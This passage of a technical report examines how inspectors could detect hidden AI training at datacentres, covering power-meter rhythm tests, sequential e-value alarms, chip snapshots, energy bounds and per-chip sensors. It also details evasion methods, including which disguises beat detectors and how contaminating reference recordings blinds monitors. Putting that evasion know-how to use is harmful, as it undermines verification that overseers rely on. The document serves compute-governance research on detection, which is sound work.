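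How serious this is depends on whether the copies of the model work in step. If 20,000 chips run 2,500 separate copies, each with its own cycle, their combined power swing is only as large as that of 50 copies in step, so the site meter should show fairly little variation. The job would look much more like training if the software made all the copies wait for each other before starting the next round of documents.

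Power fluctuations caused by the chips' power controllers should average out in a similar way, because each chip has its own controller. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or constantly busy.

An inspector could reduce false alarms by keeping a list of known frequencies for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Making the list requires access to the site's hardware. For batch jobs, the inspector could also compare the time of an alarm with the operator's register and ask to see the job that was running.

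The detector can also miss part of a training run. If the borrowed chips run only rollouts for reinforcement learning, the copies of the model don't have to exchange results every second, so the site meter may show no training rhythm.

### Permitted training at the capped site

An inspector at the capped site expects to find a rhythm, because training below a limit is lawful there. The detector reports the score of the best path, not the number of runs or how many chips each one uses. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it would also pick up permitted training, and that judging the size of a run would require energy readings, which put only a loose limit on how much computation could be hidden.

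The tests included permitted jobs, but only small ones. Each of the eight background jobs in the main test made up 1.25 percent of the load, and removing them all changed the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. A permitted run with 20 percent of the load would stand out far more. If such runs were common in the comparison traces, the threshold would have to rise, and the detector would miss more of the runs the inspector is looking for.

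The strength of the rhythm is also a poor guide to how many chips a job uses. In the simulations, a fine-tuning job's power drops by about 80 percent from its peak in each cycle, compared with 30 percent for a training run. After adjustment for the different phase lengths, a fine-tuning job causes as large a swing as a training run on nearly twice as many chips.

The spectrum can still help the inspector judge whether a dozen entries in the register were separate jobs. If twelve equal jobs run at the same time at twelve different frequencies, each causes a twelfth of the power swing that a single run on all the chips would cause. Strength in the spectrum scales with the square of the swing, so each job's rhythm is 1/144 as strong as the single run's. One dominant rhythm would therefore be hard to reconcile with twelve unrelated jobs in the register.

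But it wouldn't be proof, because twelve copies of the same fine-tuning job can have almost the same frequency, and in 16-second frames the detector can't separate rhythms less than about 1/16 Hz apart. Separate jobs might even synchronise. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) considers this possibility for a campus full of nearly identical runs and fine-tuning jobs that share a power limit, where a high total load slows all the chips at once. If they did synchronise, a dozen lawful jobs could look like one run above the cap.

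### Detection rates against disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who know how the detector works and try to hide from it. They tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. At 43 of them, the detector still found at least 95 percent of the runs in a five-minute window.

The most effective of these disguises hid 55 percent of the windows, and a variant of it hid 73 percent. Neither should slow the chips down, but both make the model learn less from the same amount of computation. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model with 30 million parameters, reaching the same quality took 267 percent more compute with the first disguise and 93 percent more with the variant. Adjusting the training settings to suit the variant reduced its figure to 81 percent. At the example site, 93 percent more compute would extend training from 39 nights to 75.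 Nobody has measured how much extra compute a large model would need.

These tests also lacked a large serving load. A disguised run on a small share of a busy site would presumably be harder to find than it was in these tests, because the disguise weakens a rhythm that noise from serving already partly covers.

A search that adds up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of following only the best one, raised detection from 45 to 61 percent against the first disguise and from 28 to 36 percent against the variant. Watching for longer helped much more. Over a full day, the inspector's test caught 87 percent of the runs that used the variant.

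## How a run's duration and total compute change the chance of detection

An operator can do a fixed amount of training quickly on many chips or slowly on few. At the example site, 10^25 FLOP takes 39 nights on 20,000 borrowed chips and 386 nights on 2,000. The slower run leaves a fainter trace each night, but it gives the inspector ten times as many nights to detect it. These effects nearly cancel out for random checks of the chips' own records, but the slower run is harder to detect with either the rhythm search or the energy total.

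### Random checks of the chips' records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how many chips an inspector must examine to catch a large training run. Under the paper's proposal, software built into each chip takes a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments and stores it where the operator can't change it. The inspector picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks the operator to show which training run produced the weights, so a single fingerprint the operator can't explain is enough to expose the run.

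Suppose the operator has C chips, each able to perform a FLOP per day, and uses some of them for a run of H FLOP lasting T days. Each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. An inspector who wants to catch the run with probability P has to examine n chips every T_m days, where

n ≥ [ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)] × T_m / T

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).

H / aT is the smallest number of chips that can finish the run in time, so H / aTC is their share of the fleet. The other factor in q is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the inspection period. That chance is 95 percent with a snapshot every ten days and an inspection every 30 days.

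At the example site, 317 of the 50,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year if they ran around the clock at peak speed. The inspector would have to examine about 380 chips a year, or 31 a month, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting them. A real run achieves less than peak speed, so it occupies more chips and is easier to find.

If the operator uses a kth of the chips for k times as long, each inspected chip is k times less likely to have taken part. But the inspector also examines k times as many chips before the run ends. The chance of detection is

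1 − (1 − b/k)^(kn),

where b is the share of chips in the original run and n is now the number of inspections during the original duration. The expected number of incriminating chips is b × n whatever k is. Shavit found that stretching a run up to 100 times lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, for runs that start with up to 20 percent of the chips. At 20 percent it falls from 90 to 87 percent. The off-peak run at the example site starts with 40 percent of the chips, and there the formula gives a slightly larger drop, from 90 to 84 percent.

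Training only at night doesn't help the operator hide the run. Shavit proves that spreading the same work over more chips, each for less time, can't lower the chance of detection.

Total compute affects the chance of detection much more than duration does. At 31 inspections a month, a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP has about a 20 percent chance of being caught, one of 10^25 has a 90 percent chance, and one of 10^26 is almost certain to be caught. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit's own table lists 24,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) and 60 to catch one of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

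These figures apply to the serving-only site, where any training snapshot is evidence of a violation. At the capped site, a snapshot from before the run crossed its limit doesn't prove a violation. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

The calculation also depends on records that today's chips don't keep. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip compute metering as still needing research and development. Shavit's scheme would also require operators to keep a full record of each run's data and settings, and inspectors to recognise tampered chips. The chip's software has no simple way to tell training from other work, so Shavit expects some chips would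 have to be exempt at first.

### Adding up five-minute windows

A site meter works without relying on the chips, but the rhythm detector raises about one false alarm a night, so an alarm in a single five-minute window is weak evidence for an accusation. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one judgment about the run.

They start with the detector's scores for 5,000 simulated windows in which no main training run is present. Each new window gets a p-value, which is small if few of these reference windows score as high:

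p = (1 + number of reference windows with at least the same score) / 5,001.

They convert it into a measure of evidence,

e = 1 / (2√p),

and multiply the values of e from successive windows. The test raises an alarm when the product first exceeds 1,000.

A window that outscores all 5,000 reference windows has a p-value of 1/5,001 and an e-value of about 35. Two such windows give a product of about 1,250, so a clear training rhythm sets off the alarm after ten minutes. In that time, 20,000 chips at the example site perform about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. A window at the cutoff for the top 1 percent multiplies the product by 5, one at the cutoff for the top quarter leaves it unchanged, and the lowest-scoring window halves it.

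The conversion works because e averages no more than 1 when there is nothing to find. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value. Vovk and Wang (2019) show in *E-values* that κp^(κ−1) has this property for any κ between 0 and 1, and Kimpson and colleagues use κ = ½. The product of the e-values behaves like the money of an inspector who starts with one dollar and bets all of it on each window. If there is nothing to find, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however many windows the inspector checks.

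In the simulations, the test raised three false alarms at 2,000 honest sites over a day, consistent with that limit. Kimpson and colleagues then applied it to 200 day-long runs using each of the two disguises that had hidden the most windows.

| Time observed | First disguise: runs flagged | Variant: runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | – |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
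| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The variant evades detection better than its average suggests, because the 27 percent of windows it leaves detectable are concentrated in some runs. In others, the detector found the rhythm hardly more often than it raised false alarms. If every window had an independent 27 percent chance of detection, 98 percent of runs would produce at least one detection within an hour. For 25 of the 200 runs, the product doesn't grow on average, so this test would never flag them, no matter how long the inspector watched.

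Larger disguised runs are therefore more likely to be caught, but only up to a point. The variant needs 93 percent more compute, so a run equivalent to 10^23 FLOP of ordinary training would take 6.7 hours at the example site. By then, the test had flagged about three quarters of the runs in the study. A run equivalent to 10^24 FLOP would take more than seven nights, which is long enough for the test to flag nearly all the runs it can catch. A run ten times larger again would have about the same chance of escaping, one in eight.

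Those figures apply to a real site only if its serving load doesn't hide the training run's rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues also kept each run's rhythm and background fixed for the whole day. They didn't test a run that stops every morning and resumes in the evening on a different number of chips, which may have a different rhythm each night.

### Runs that train only at night

A nine-hour night has 108 windows, and the other 15 hours of the day have 180. If a site trains only at night, those 180 windows contain no training. In a window without training, every value of p is equally likely, and ln e averages ½ − ln 2, or about −0.19. The daytime windows therefore lower the log of the product by about 35, which divides the product by about 10^15.

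If the inspector starts the test in the morning, the night windows have to make up this loss before the test can raise an alarm. They have to add about 42 to the log instead of 7, which takes 12 perfect windows instead of two. If the rhythm is clear, this only means that the alarm comes after an hour instead of ten minutes, but if the rhythm is faint, it can prevent the alarm altogether.

Suppose that some share of the night windows score higher than everything in the reference set and the rest look like ordinary serving. A test that uses only the night hours gains evidence on average if that share is above 5 percent. A test that runs around the clock needs 14 percent, because the night windows must also make up for the evidence it loses during the day. At 10 percent, a run would eventually trigger the night-only test but probably not the around-the-clock test.

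The inspector should fix the night hours before seeing the scores, because the limit on false alarms holds only if each bet is placed before its outcome is known. An inspector who looks back over a day and picks the most suspicious starting point has 288 to choose from. Each has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm, so the limit on the overall chance rises from 0.1 to 29 percent. The inspector can choose tonight's hours using last week's traffic or the operator's declared schedule, since neither depends on tonight's scores.

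Testing the same fixed hours could give the operator a reason to train at other times. But Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they depend on each other. The inspector can therefore divide the starting dollar equally among 24 tests, each covering a nine-hour block that begins at a different hour. For one test to raise the alarm alone, its share must grow 24,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which takes three perfect windows instead of two when the rhythm is clear.

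A higher κ would also reduce the losses. With κ = 0.9, an honest window lowers the log by only 0.005, so the 180 daytime windows together lower it by less than 1. A perfect window also raises the log by much less, so ten are needed to raise the alarm, but an inspector with many nights can wait for them. If 3 percent of night windows were perfect and the rest honest, the test with κ = ½ would be unlikely ever to raise an alarm, while the test with κ = 0.9 would take about four nights on average. A higher κ might therefore catch some of the 25 runs that escaped for good, though not those that look almost exactly like an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues report results only for κ = ½.

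### Long honest periods before a run

The figures so far are for a test that starts on the same day as the run. If the inspector has instead already watched an honest site for 100 nights, the log of the product is about −2,090. Even a perfect rhythm would then need more than five nights to bring the product back above 1,000, and a rhythm that adds 0.1 to the log per window would need more than six months.

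The usual remedy is to keep old honest windows from counting against new evidence. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a general method for detecting a change that starts at an unknown time. One version updates the evidence M after each window by

M_new = e × max(M_old, 1).

If the accumulated evidence has fallen below 1, the inspector resets it to 1. A run that begins after 100 nights of honest operation then sets off the alarm as quickly as one that begins on the first night.

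Starting again so often gives an honest site many more chances to set off a false alarm. An alarm threshold of 1,000 now guarantees only that an honest site will average at least 1,000 windows, or about nine nights, between false alarms. To guarantee an average of at least ten years, the threshold has to be about 400,000.

The higher threshold delays detection only a little. A clear rhythm passes 400,000 after four perfect windows, or 20 minutes. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) states that, for such tests in general, the shortest possible delay grows in proportion to ln(A) / D, where A is the average time between false alarms and D measures how much the windows with training differ from those without. So making false alarms 1,000 times rarer adds the same delay whether they were common or rare before.

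More nights improve detection only if windows from an honest site are as independent as the test assumes. A batch job with a slight rhythm that runs every night would keep adding evidence against an honest operator. If it raised the log by 0.1 per window on average, the simple test would raise a false alarm after about 70 windows, less than six hours into the first night. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a persistent background could make a real site's false alarms correlated over weeks. The reference windows therefore have to include the site's normal night work.

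### Fewer chips and a weaker rhythm

For a faint signal in noise, D in the formula for the delay is roughly proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio grows with the square of the number of chips, so D grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of chips. If the operator halves the chips, the run takes twice as many nights, but the inspector needs about 16 times as many windows to detect it. The operator therefore benefits from a longer run on fewer chips, which is not the case with random inspections.

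An operator can't usefully extend a run indefinitely, because a run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible run from trends in those improvements. If the operator allows a year, as in the earlier table of fleet sizes, reaching 10^25 FLOP at the example site takes at least 2,110 chips every night. In the earlier illustration with independent serving copies, such a run has a signal-to-noise ratio of 23, far above the roughly 2 that the detector needs. A run just below the detection limit of 630 chips would take 3.4 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 122 nights to reach 10^24, the draft treaty's ban threshold.

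So with independent serving copies and H100-class chips, the rhythm search could stop the operator from hiding a 10^25 run by spreading it over more nights, but not a 10^24 run. This result doesn't hold for every site. Rubin chips are about four times as fast at 16 bits, so 630 of them would reach 10^25 in about 306 nights. In a fleet ten times larger than the example site, the detection limit rises to 2,000 chips, and even H100s would reach 10^25 in 386 nights. A 1 percent correlation between the serving copies would also hide the 2,110-chip run.

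Combining data from many nights makes somewhat smaller runs detectable, because a run whose signal is too weak to cross the threshold in one window can still raise the average score. Nobody has measured how much this helps when the serving load is large.

### Why energy evidence doesn't improve with time

An energy meter has two kinds of error. Random noise raises some readings and lowers others, so its average shrinks as readings accumulate. A calibration error shifts every reading in the same way, so collecting readings over more nights doesn't reduce it. If a meter reads 1 percent too low at the example site's idle night load of 34.5 megawatts, it misses 0.345 megawatts, roughly what 600 chips add when they train instead of idling.

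An inspector could cancel a constant calibration error by comparing the site with its own past, but this wouldn't remove the uncertainty behind the hidden-compute bound β, which comes mostly from the energy per operation and the overhead. Kimpson and colleagues leave meter noise out of β because it averages away over time. The operator controls the remaining quantities and can keep them at favourable values every night.

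β is a fraction of capacity over the observed period, so the amount of hidden work that it allows grows in direct proportion to time. At peak 16-bit speed, the example site's 50,000 chips could perform 4.3 × 10^24 operations a day. If the A100 bounds applied to the whole site, the energy total would leave room for the following amounts.

| What the inspector knows | β | Hidden operations per day | Days to reach 10^25 |
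|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and number format | 1.16 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2 |
| Also re-runs the declared work at the operator's clock speed | 0.34 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7 |
| All the restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues consider | 0.059 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 39 |
| Also measures the overhead on site | 0.030 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 77 |

This is only an illustration, since the bounds apply to single chips. The 39 days here match the 39 nights of off-peak training because the run uses 15 percent of the site's chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, or 6 percent of its capacity, which is almost exactly 0.059. Even with every restriction in place, a run on all 20,000 spare chips would only just be detectable from the energy total.

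If the inspector could rule out hidden work during the day by other means, the bound would apply only to the nine night hours. A bound of 0.059 would allow just under 10^23 hidden operations a night, so a run of 10^25 operations would take 105 nights. An operator could stay within the bound by using fewer chips for longer.

The energy total can therefore set a minimum duration for a run of a given size, but it can't rule out a run spread over a long enough period. With a β of 0.059, the example site could hide up to 9.3 × 10^25 operations over a year. A run of 10^26 operations would slightly exceed that limit, while one of 10^25 would use only 11 percent of it.

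Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at plants that process plutonium in bulk. The more a plant processes, the more missing material a fixed percentage error in measurement can hide, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of MIT found that the International Atomic Energy Agency couldn't meet its detection goals at large plants of this kind, for political as well as technical reasons.

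### Run size, evidence and false alarms

The next table compares fast and slow runs at the example site. The two rhythm columns give the signal-to-noise ratio from the earlier illustration. A steady rhythm is visible in a single window when this ratio is about 2 or higher. The last column gives the run's work as a percentage of the hidden work that a β of 0.059 allows over the same number of days. The energy total can rule out a run only if this figure is above 100 percent.

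| Total compute | Chips | Nights | Night windows | Rhythm, independent copies | Rhythm, 1% correlation | Share of the room left by energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 20,000 | 4 | 417 | 3,300 | 87 | About 100% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 630 | 122 | 13,200 | 2 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 211 | 365 | 39,400 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20,000 | 39 | 4,170 | 3,300 | 87 | About 100% |
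| 10^25 FLOP | 2,110 | 365 | 39,400 | 23 | 0.4 | 11% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 20,000 | 386 | 41,700 | 3,300 | 87 | About 100% |

For a given number of chips, more total compute means more nights of training, but it doesn't strengthen the rhythm or improve the energy evidence. Total compute matters mainly because a larger run needs more chips to finish within a year. At this site, a 10^26 run on few chips would take too long to be practical, but a 10^24 run can use so few chips that neither measurement would detect it.

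An inspectorate that watches many sites also has to limit the total number of false alarms. The following table assumes 108 windows every night and 100 honest sites whose windows meet the test's assumptions.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per site | False alarms at 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any window above the 1% threshold | 394 a year | 39,400 a year |
| A new test every night, threshold 1,000 | At most 0.37 a year | At most 37 a year |
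| One test that never restarts, threshold 1,000 | At most 0.001 in total | At most 0.1 in total |
| Continual restarts, threshold 1,000 | At most 39 a year | At most 3,900 a year |
| Continual restarts, threshold 400,000 | At most 0.1 a year | At most 10 a year |

The test that never restarts has by far the fewest false alarms, but it is nearly useless against a run that begins after a long honest period. Restarting the test continually with the high threshold avoids that weakness and still produces few enough alarms for inspectors to follow up each one. The alarms may come in clusters, however, because many sites could set them off in the same week if they install the same batch software and it has a regular rhythm.

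False alarms add up much faster if the inspector monitors chips instead of sites. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) monitored the current of a single H200 and found all 188 short episodes of hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip at the example site had the same rate, the inspector would receive about 136,000 false alarms a day.

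## Checking individual accelerators for training during declared serving

A site meter measures the combined power of every chip. At the example site, fluctuations in serving power could hide a training run on 1 percent of the chips, and a regularly scheduled batch job could be mistaken for training. A sensor on one chip measures that chip alone, so if the chip trains all night, the sensor records it whether the run uses 200 chips or 20,000.

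A fast sensor also records how power changes within each training step. After the forward and backward passes, the chip updates the weights (the optimizer update). During this update it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power dips. Inference has only the forward pass, so it has no such update. The dip is too short for a meter that reports twice a second.

Kimpson and colleagues expect that agreements will rarely allow sensors this close to the chips. An inspector would probably have only a few, placed on a random sample of chips or used to follow up an unclear result from the site meter.

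### Recognising training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at about ten million readings a second. The recordings covered inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 language models, plus 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted recordings of models that were not in its training data into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Accuracy was still 95 percent when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

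Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises that slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A classifier trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the hardest one. Adding a test for the optimizer update's dip raised this to at least 98 percent. They tuned that test to add no false alarms on their own recordings, so it would perform somewhat worse on new ones.

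An inspector can also try to detect training without a probe, by reading the counters built into Nvidia chips. These report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, and reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they trained it on data from eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate, which is encouraging for inspecting fleets that contain several generations of chips.

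The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the 30-second windows without training. A nine-hour night has 1,080 windows, so at that rate a chip that only served users would set off about 33 false alarms. An inspector would have to look for chips that the classifier flags for much of the night.

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise for training. The designers of two families knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When the classifier had no examples of the family being tested, it caught 43 percent of the training in one of these two, the lowest rate of all 20, and 87 percent in the other. When it had examples, it caught all the training in both. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the inspector has anticipated what the operator will do.

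The classifier also has to recognise the operator's honest work. Kimpson trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and applied them to recordings from another H200 experiment. The first, whose training data included disguised training, labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The second, trained without those examples, mislabelled only 2.4 percent of these windows but missed one hidden training run. The two experiments used different recording equipment, which may explain some of the errors. Still, a fleet that reads large archives overnight could trigger false alarms from the first classifier for hours.

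### Learning the declared work instead

An inspector can learn what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, without having to guess how training might be disguised. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach, and Kimpson's November 2026 study appears to be the first to test it with an external sensor.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson trained an algorithm called an isolation forest only on recordings of this work. It scored each five-second window higher the more the window differed from those recordings. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

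On a separate test day, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had placed inside declared serving, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. This slightly overstates the monitor's performance, because an alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began. Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. In separate tests, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows in every group of disguised training, without having learned from any of them. The tests left out the disguise that had been hardest to detect in the two earlier studies.

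The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, while the chip was idle. Less than half an hour of the monitored time was answer generation, so the true false-alarm rate during serving could be as high as six an hour. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71, so the two ranges overlapped slightly.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare. Test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplications, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A legitimate batch job that someone forgot to register would also trigger it.

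One could also reverse the method and learn only from training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a model that learned from power readings taken during the training of Llama models. It rated the training of Qwen models as similar and inference as less similar. But it also rated the training of an image classifier as less similar, so an inspector who relied on it could miss unfamiliar kinds of training.

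### When the reference contains training

A monitor that learns from declared work relies on reference recordings to define normal behaviour. These recordings come from the operator's own chips, so if some of those chips are training while the inspector records them, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal.

A few minutes of training in the recordings used to set up the monitor can be enough to make it miss hidden training. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. Training then made up just over 5 percent of those recordings, so the 5 percent rule set the threshold within the range of training's scores, and the monitor caught none of the hidden run that most resembled serving. When Kimpson instead added about four minutes of training to the 57 minutes from which the algorithm learned, the monitor missed all of a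 full fine-tuning run but still caught LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work in either case, so nothing would have warned the inspector.

A site that backfills could contaminate its own reference by accident. At the example site, training takes up 15 percent of all chip-hours, and 37.5 percent of the hours on a chip that the operator lends for nine hours every night. If an inspector recorded random chips around the clock and treated the result as serving, the reference would contain far more training than Kimpson needed to make the monitor fail.

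Daytime recordings lack the night's batch jobs, which is a problem here as it was in the rhythm search. Every declared job has to be in both the recordings the monitor learns from and the recordings that set its threshold. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the monitor flagged every window of it, which is at least easy to notice. Adding the night jobs only to the threshold recordings would stop the alarms, but the monitor could then miss training. Kimpson tested this with a monitor that had learned only from answer generation and whose threshold recordings also included idle time. It missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

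The inspector therefore needs a supervised recording, made at night, of chips known not to be training. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure in which the inspector reviews the code while the sensor records, and then needs no further access to it unless the work changes or the readings drift from the reference. They think this could be ready in under two years. But access to the code is a large concession, and an inspector may find it hard to confirm that the chip is running the code they reviewed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country.

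The operator can keep the training run going while leaving the recorded chips out of it for a few nights and giving them each declared job in turn. One night isn't enough. References that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single day wrongly flagged 29 percent of answer generation from other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. The inspector would also have to record again whenever the operator introduced a new model or batch job, which may be often at a busy service.

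The inspector should then test the monitor with a known training job. In Kimpson's study, a working monitor flagged all ordinary training, while the one whose threshold was too high because of the idle recordings flagged only 0.17 percent. A single test would have exposed the fault. At a capped site, the declared training provides such a test every night. If a monitored chip switches from serving to training and the monitor doesn't flag it, something is wrong with the reference.

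Passing this test doesn't prove that the monitor works. When the recordings used to set the threshold included 90 seconds of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed every window of the hidden run. Ordinary training is so different from serving that it exceeds even a threshold that is too high. Kimpson recommends test jobs that resemble the declared work as closely as the training an inspector is worried about would.

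### Choosing chips and hours

Probes are scarce, so the inspector has to decide where to put them. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency handles a similar problem. The agency bases the number of items it checks on the probability of finding at least one defective item, assuming that enough are defective to supply the material for a significant violation. For AI chips, the defective items correspond to the smallest group of chips that could finish a forbidden run in the time available.

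Shavit's inspectors could read a chip's stored fingerprints weeks later, but a probe records only what happens while it is attached. The inspector therefore has to sample nights as well as chips. If a share q of the eligible chips is secretly training, and a night's recording reveals training on such a chip with probability d, then n randomly chosen recordings catch the run with probability

1 − (1 − qd)^n.

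Suppose the example site has declared 20,000 chips as training tonight and 30,000 as serving. An undeclared run uses 630 of the serving chips, the number at which the rhythm search on the site meter reaches its limit. Each recording then has a 2.1 percent chance of being from a chip in the run. If the sensor always recognises training (d = 1), the inspector needs 142 recordings for a 95 percent chance of catching the run. With 20 sensors on newly chosen chips each night, that takes eight nights.

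| Undeclared run | Nights to finish | Recordings needed | Nights with 20 sensors | Compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP on 2,110 chips | 365 | 42 | 3 | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP on 630 chips | 122 | 142 | 8 | 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^24 FLOP on 211 chips | 365 | 425 | 22 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |

As with Shavit's inspections, using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator avoid detection. This makes chip sensors a good complement to the site meter, which would miss the run on 211 chips. If the sensor recognised a disguised run on only 43 percent of the chip-nights, the inspector would need 331 recordings, or 17 nights, instead of 142 recordings.

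The sample also gives a rough idea of the run's size. If 3 of 142 recordings show training, the best estimate is about 630 chips, with a plausible range of 130 to 1,850.

These figures assume a new random choice of chips every night. If the sensors stayed on the same 20 chips and the run stayed on the same 630, the chance of catching it would remain at 35 percent however long the inspector waited. Reassigning jobs among the chips every night would give fixed sensors a new chance of catching the run, but the operator controls the assignment and could keep the run off chips it knows have sensors. One remedy is to install more sensors than the inspector reads on any night and keep secret which ones are read.

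The operator should file the list of lent chips before the inspector draws the sample. Otherwise it could add a chip after learning that the chip had a sensor. The list should also give the time of each handover, because a chip that has started its declared training would look like a violation if the list still showed it as serving.

Sensors are best placed on chips in different servers. A large run usually occupies all the chips in a server, so a second sensor there adds little.

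Ten minutes of recording is nearly as informative as nine hours for a chip that trains all night, so an inspector who can switch between chips without moving equipment does better to record many of them briefly. Longer recordings are better for detecting training that runs in bursts between users' requests. Some recordings should also be made in the daytime, because an operator that expected checks only during off-peak hours could train outside them.

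Sampling also keeps false alarms to a more manageable number. At the rate in Kimpson's study, twenty sensors running for nine hours a night would produce about 20. The study's single false alarm took up less than 0.1 percent of the idle time, so the inspector could investigate only when a sensor stays in alarm for, say, ten minutes. That would still catch training that continues through the night, but not training in short bursts.

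### Trust, cost and scale

Counters need no sampling, because software can read them on every chip in the fleet. But the software belongs to the operator, who could make it report invented values or replay readings from a night without training. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the operator can't alter the readings at the source or on their way to the inspector, and can't replace the monitoring program. They leave the hardware needed to ensure this as an open problem.

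A probe belongs to the inspector, but using it requires physical access and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a permanent presence on site. Both probe studies used a plug-in card with its own power cable, but many data-centre chips sit directly on a server board and have no such cable. Baker and colleagues write that measuring single chips precisely may require changing the server's design to fit a part between the chip and its power supply. Covering every data-centre chip would take millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate, and Kimpson didn't test a probe that measures several GPUs at once.

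The sensors also need seals that show tampering, and inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables that bypass the sensors. The operator also has reason to be wary of the sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of models, and even users' text, from similar physical signals. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the operator examine a random selection of the sensors and keeping the readings on site.

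An inspector could combine the two methods by reading counters on every chip and using probes on a random sample to check the counters' readings. Rahman and Tajdari made such a comparison on a desktop computer with one GPU. During ordinary work, each additional watt on the power counter went with an additional 0.97 watts at the wall socket, with a typical error of 38 watts. In some disguised runs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary work, and the GPU's counters didn't measure this power. If 630 of the 30,000 serving chips reported false values and each comparison reliably exposed them, 142 random comparisons would again give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

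All of this evidence comes from small systems. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight GPUs in one machine and caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training spread over several chips. That suggests larger runs may be easier to recognise, since their chips have to exchange data. The probe studies used one GPU each, and Kimpson's declared work came from a single model with 168 million parameters. A commercial fleet serves many models, each hundreds or thousands of times larger, under loads that change by the hour. Kimpson didn't test how much longer the reference would have to be for such a fleet, or whether a reference from one chip would work on another.

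## Auditing job records when some off-peak training is permitted

A power meter or chip sensor can show that training ran last night, but not which model was trained. A hundred small training jobs in a capped site's register could be separate experiments or one run that resumed from its checkpoint every evening. To enforce a limit on total compute, the inspector therefore needs accounts for each model that cover every night it trained.

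The audit starts with the operator's list of jobs and the chip-hours each one used. The inspector then links the jobs through their checkpoints, compares the totals with energy and traffic records, and recomputes a random sample of the work.

### Job lists and checkpoint chains

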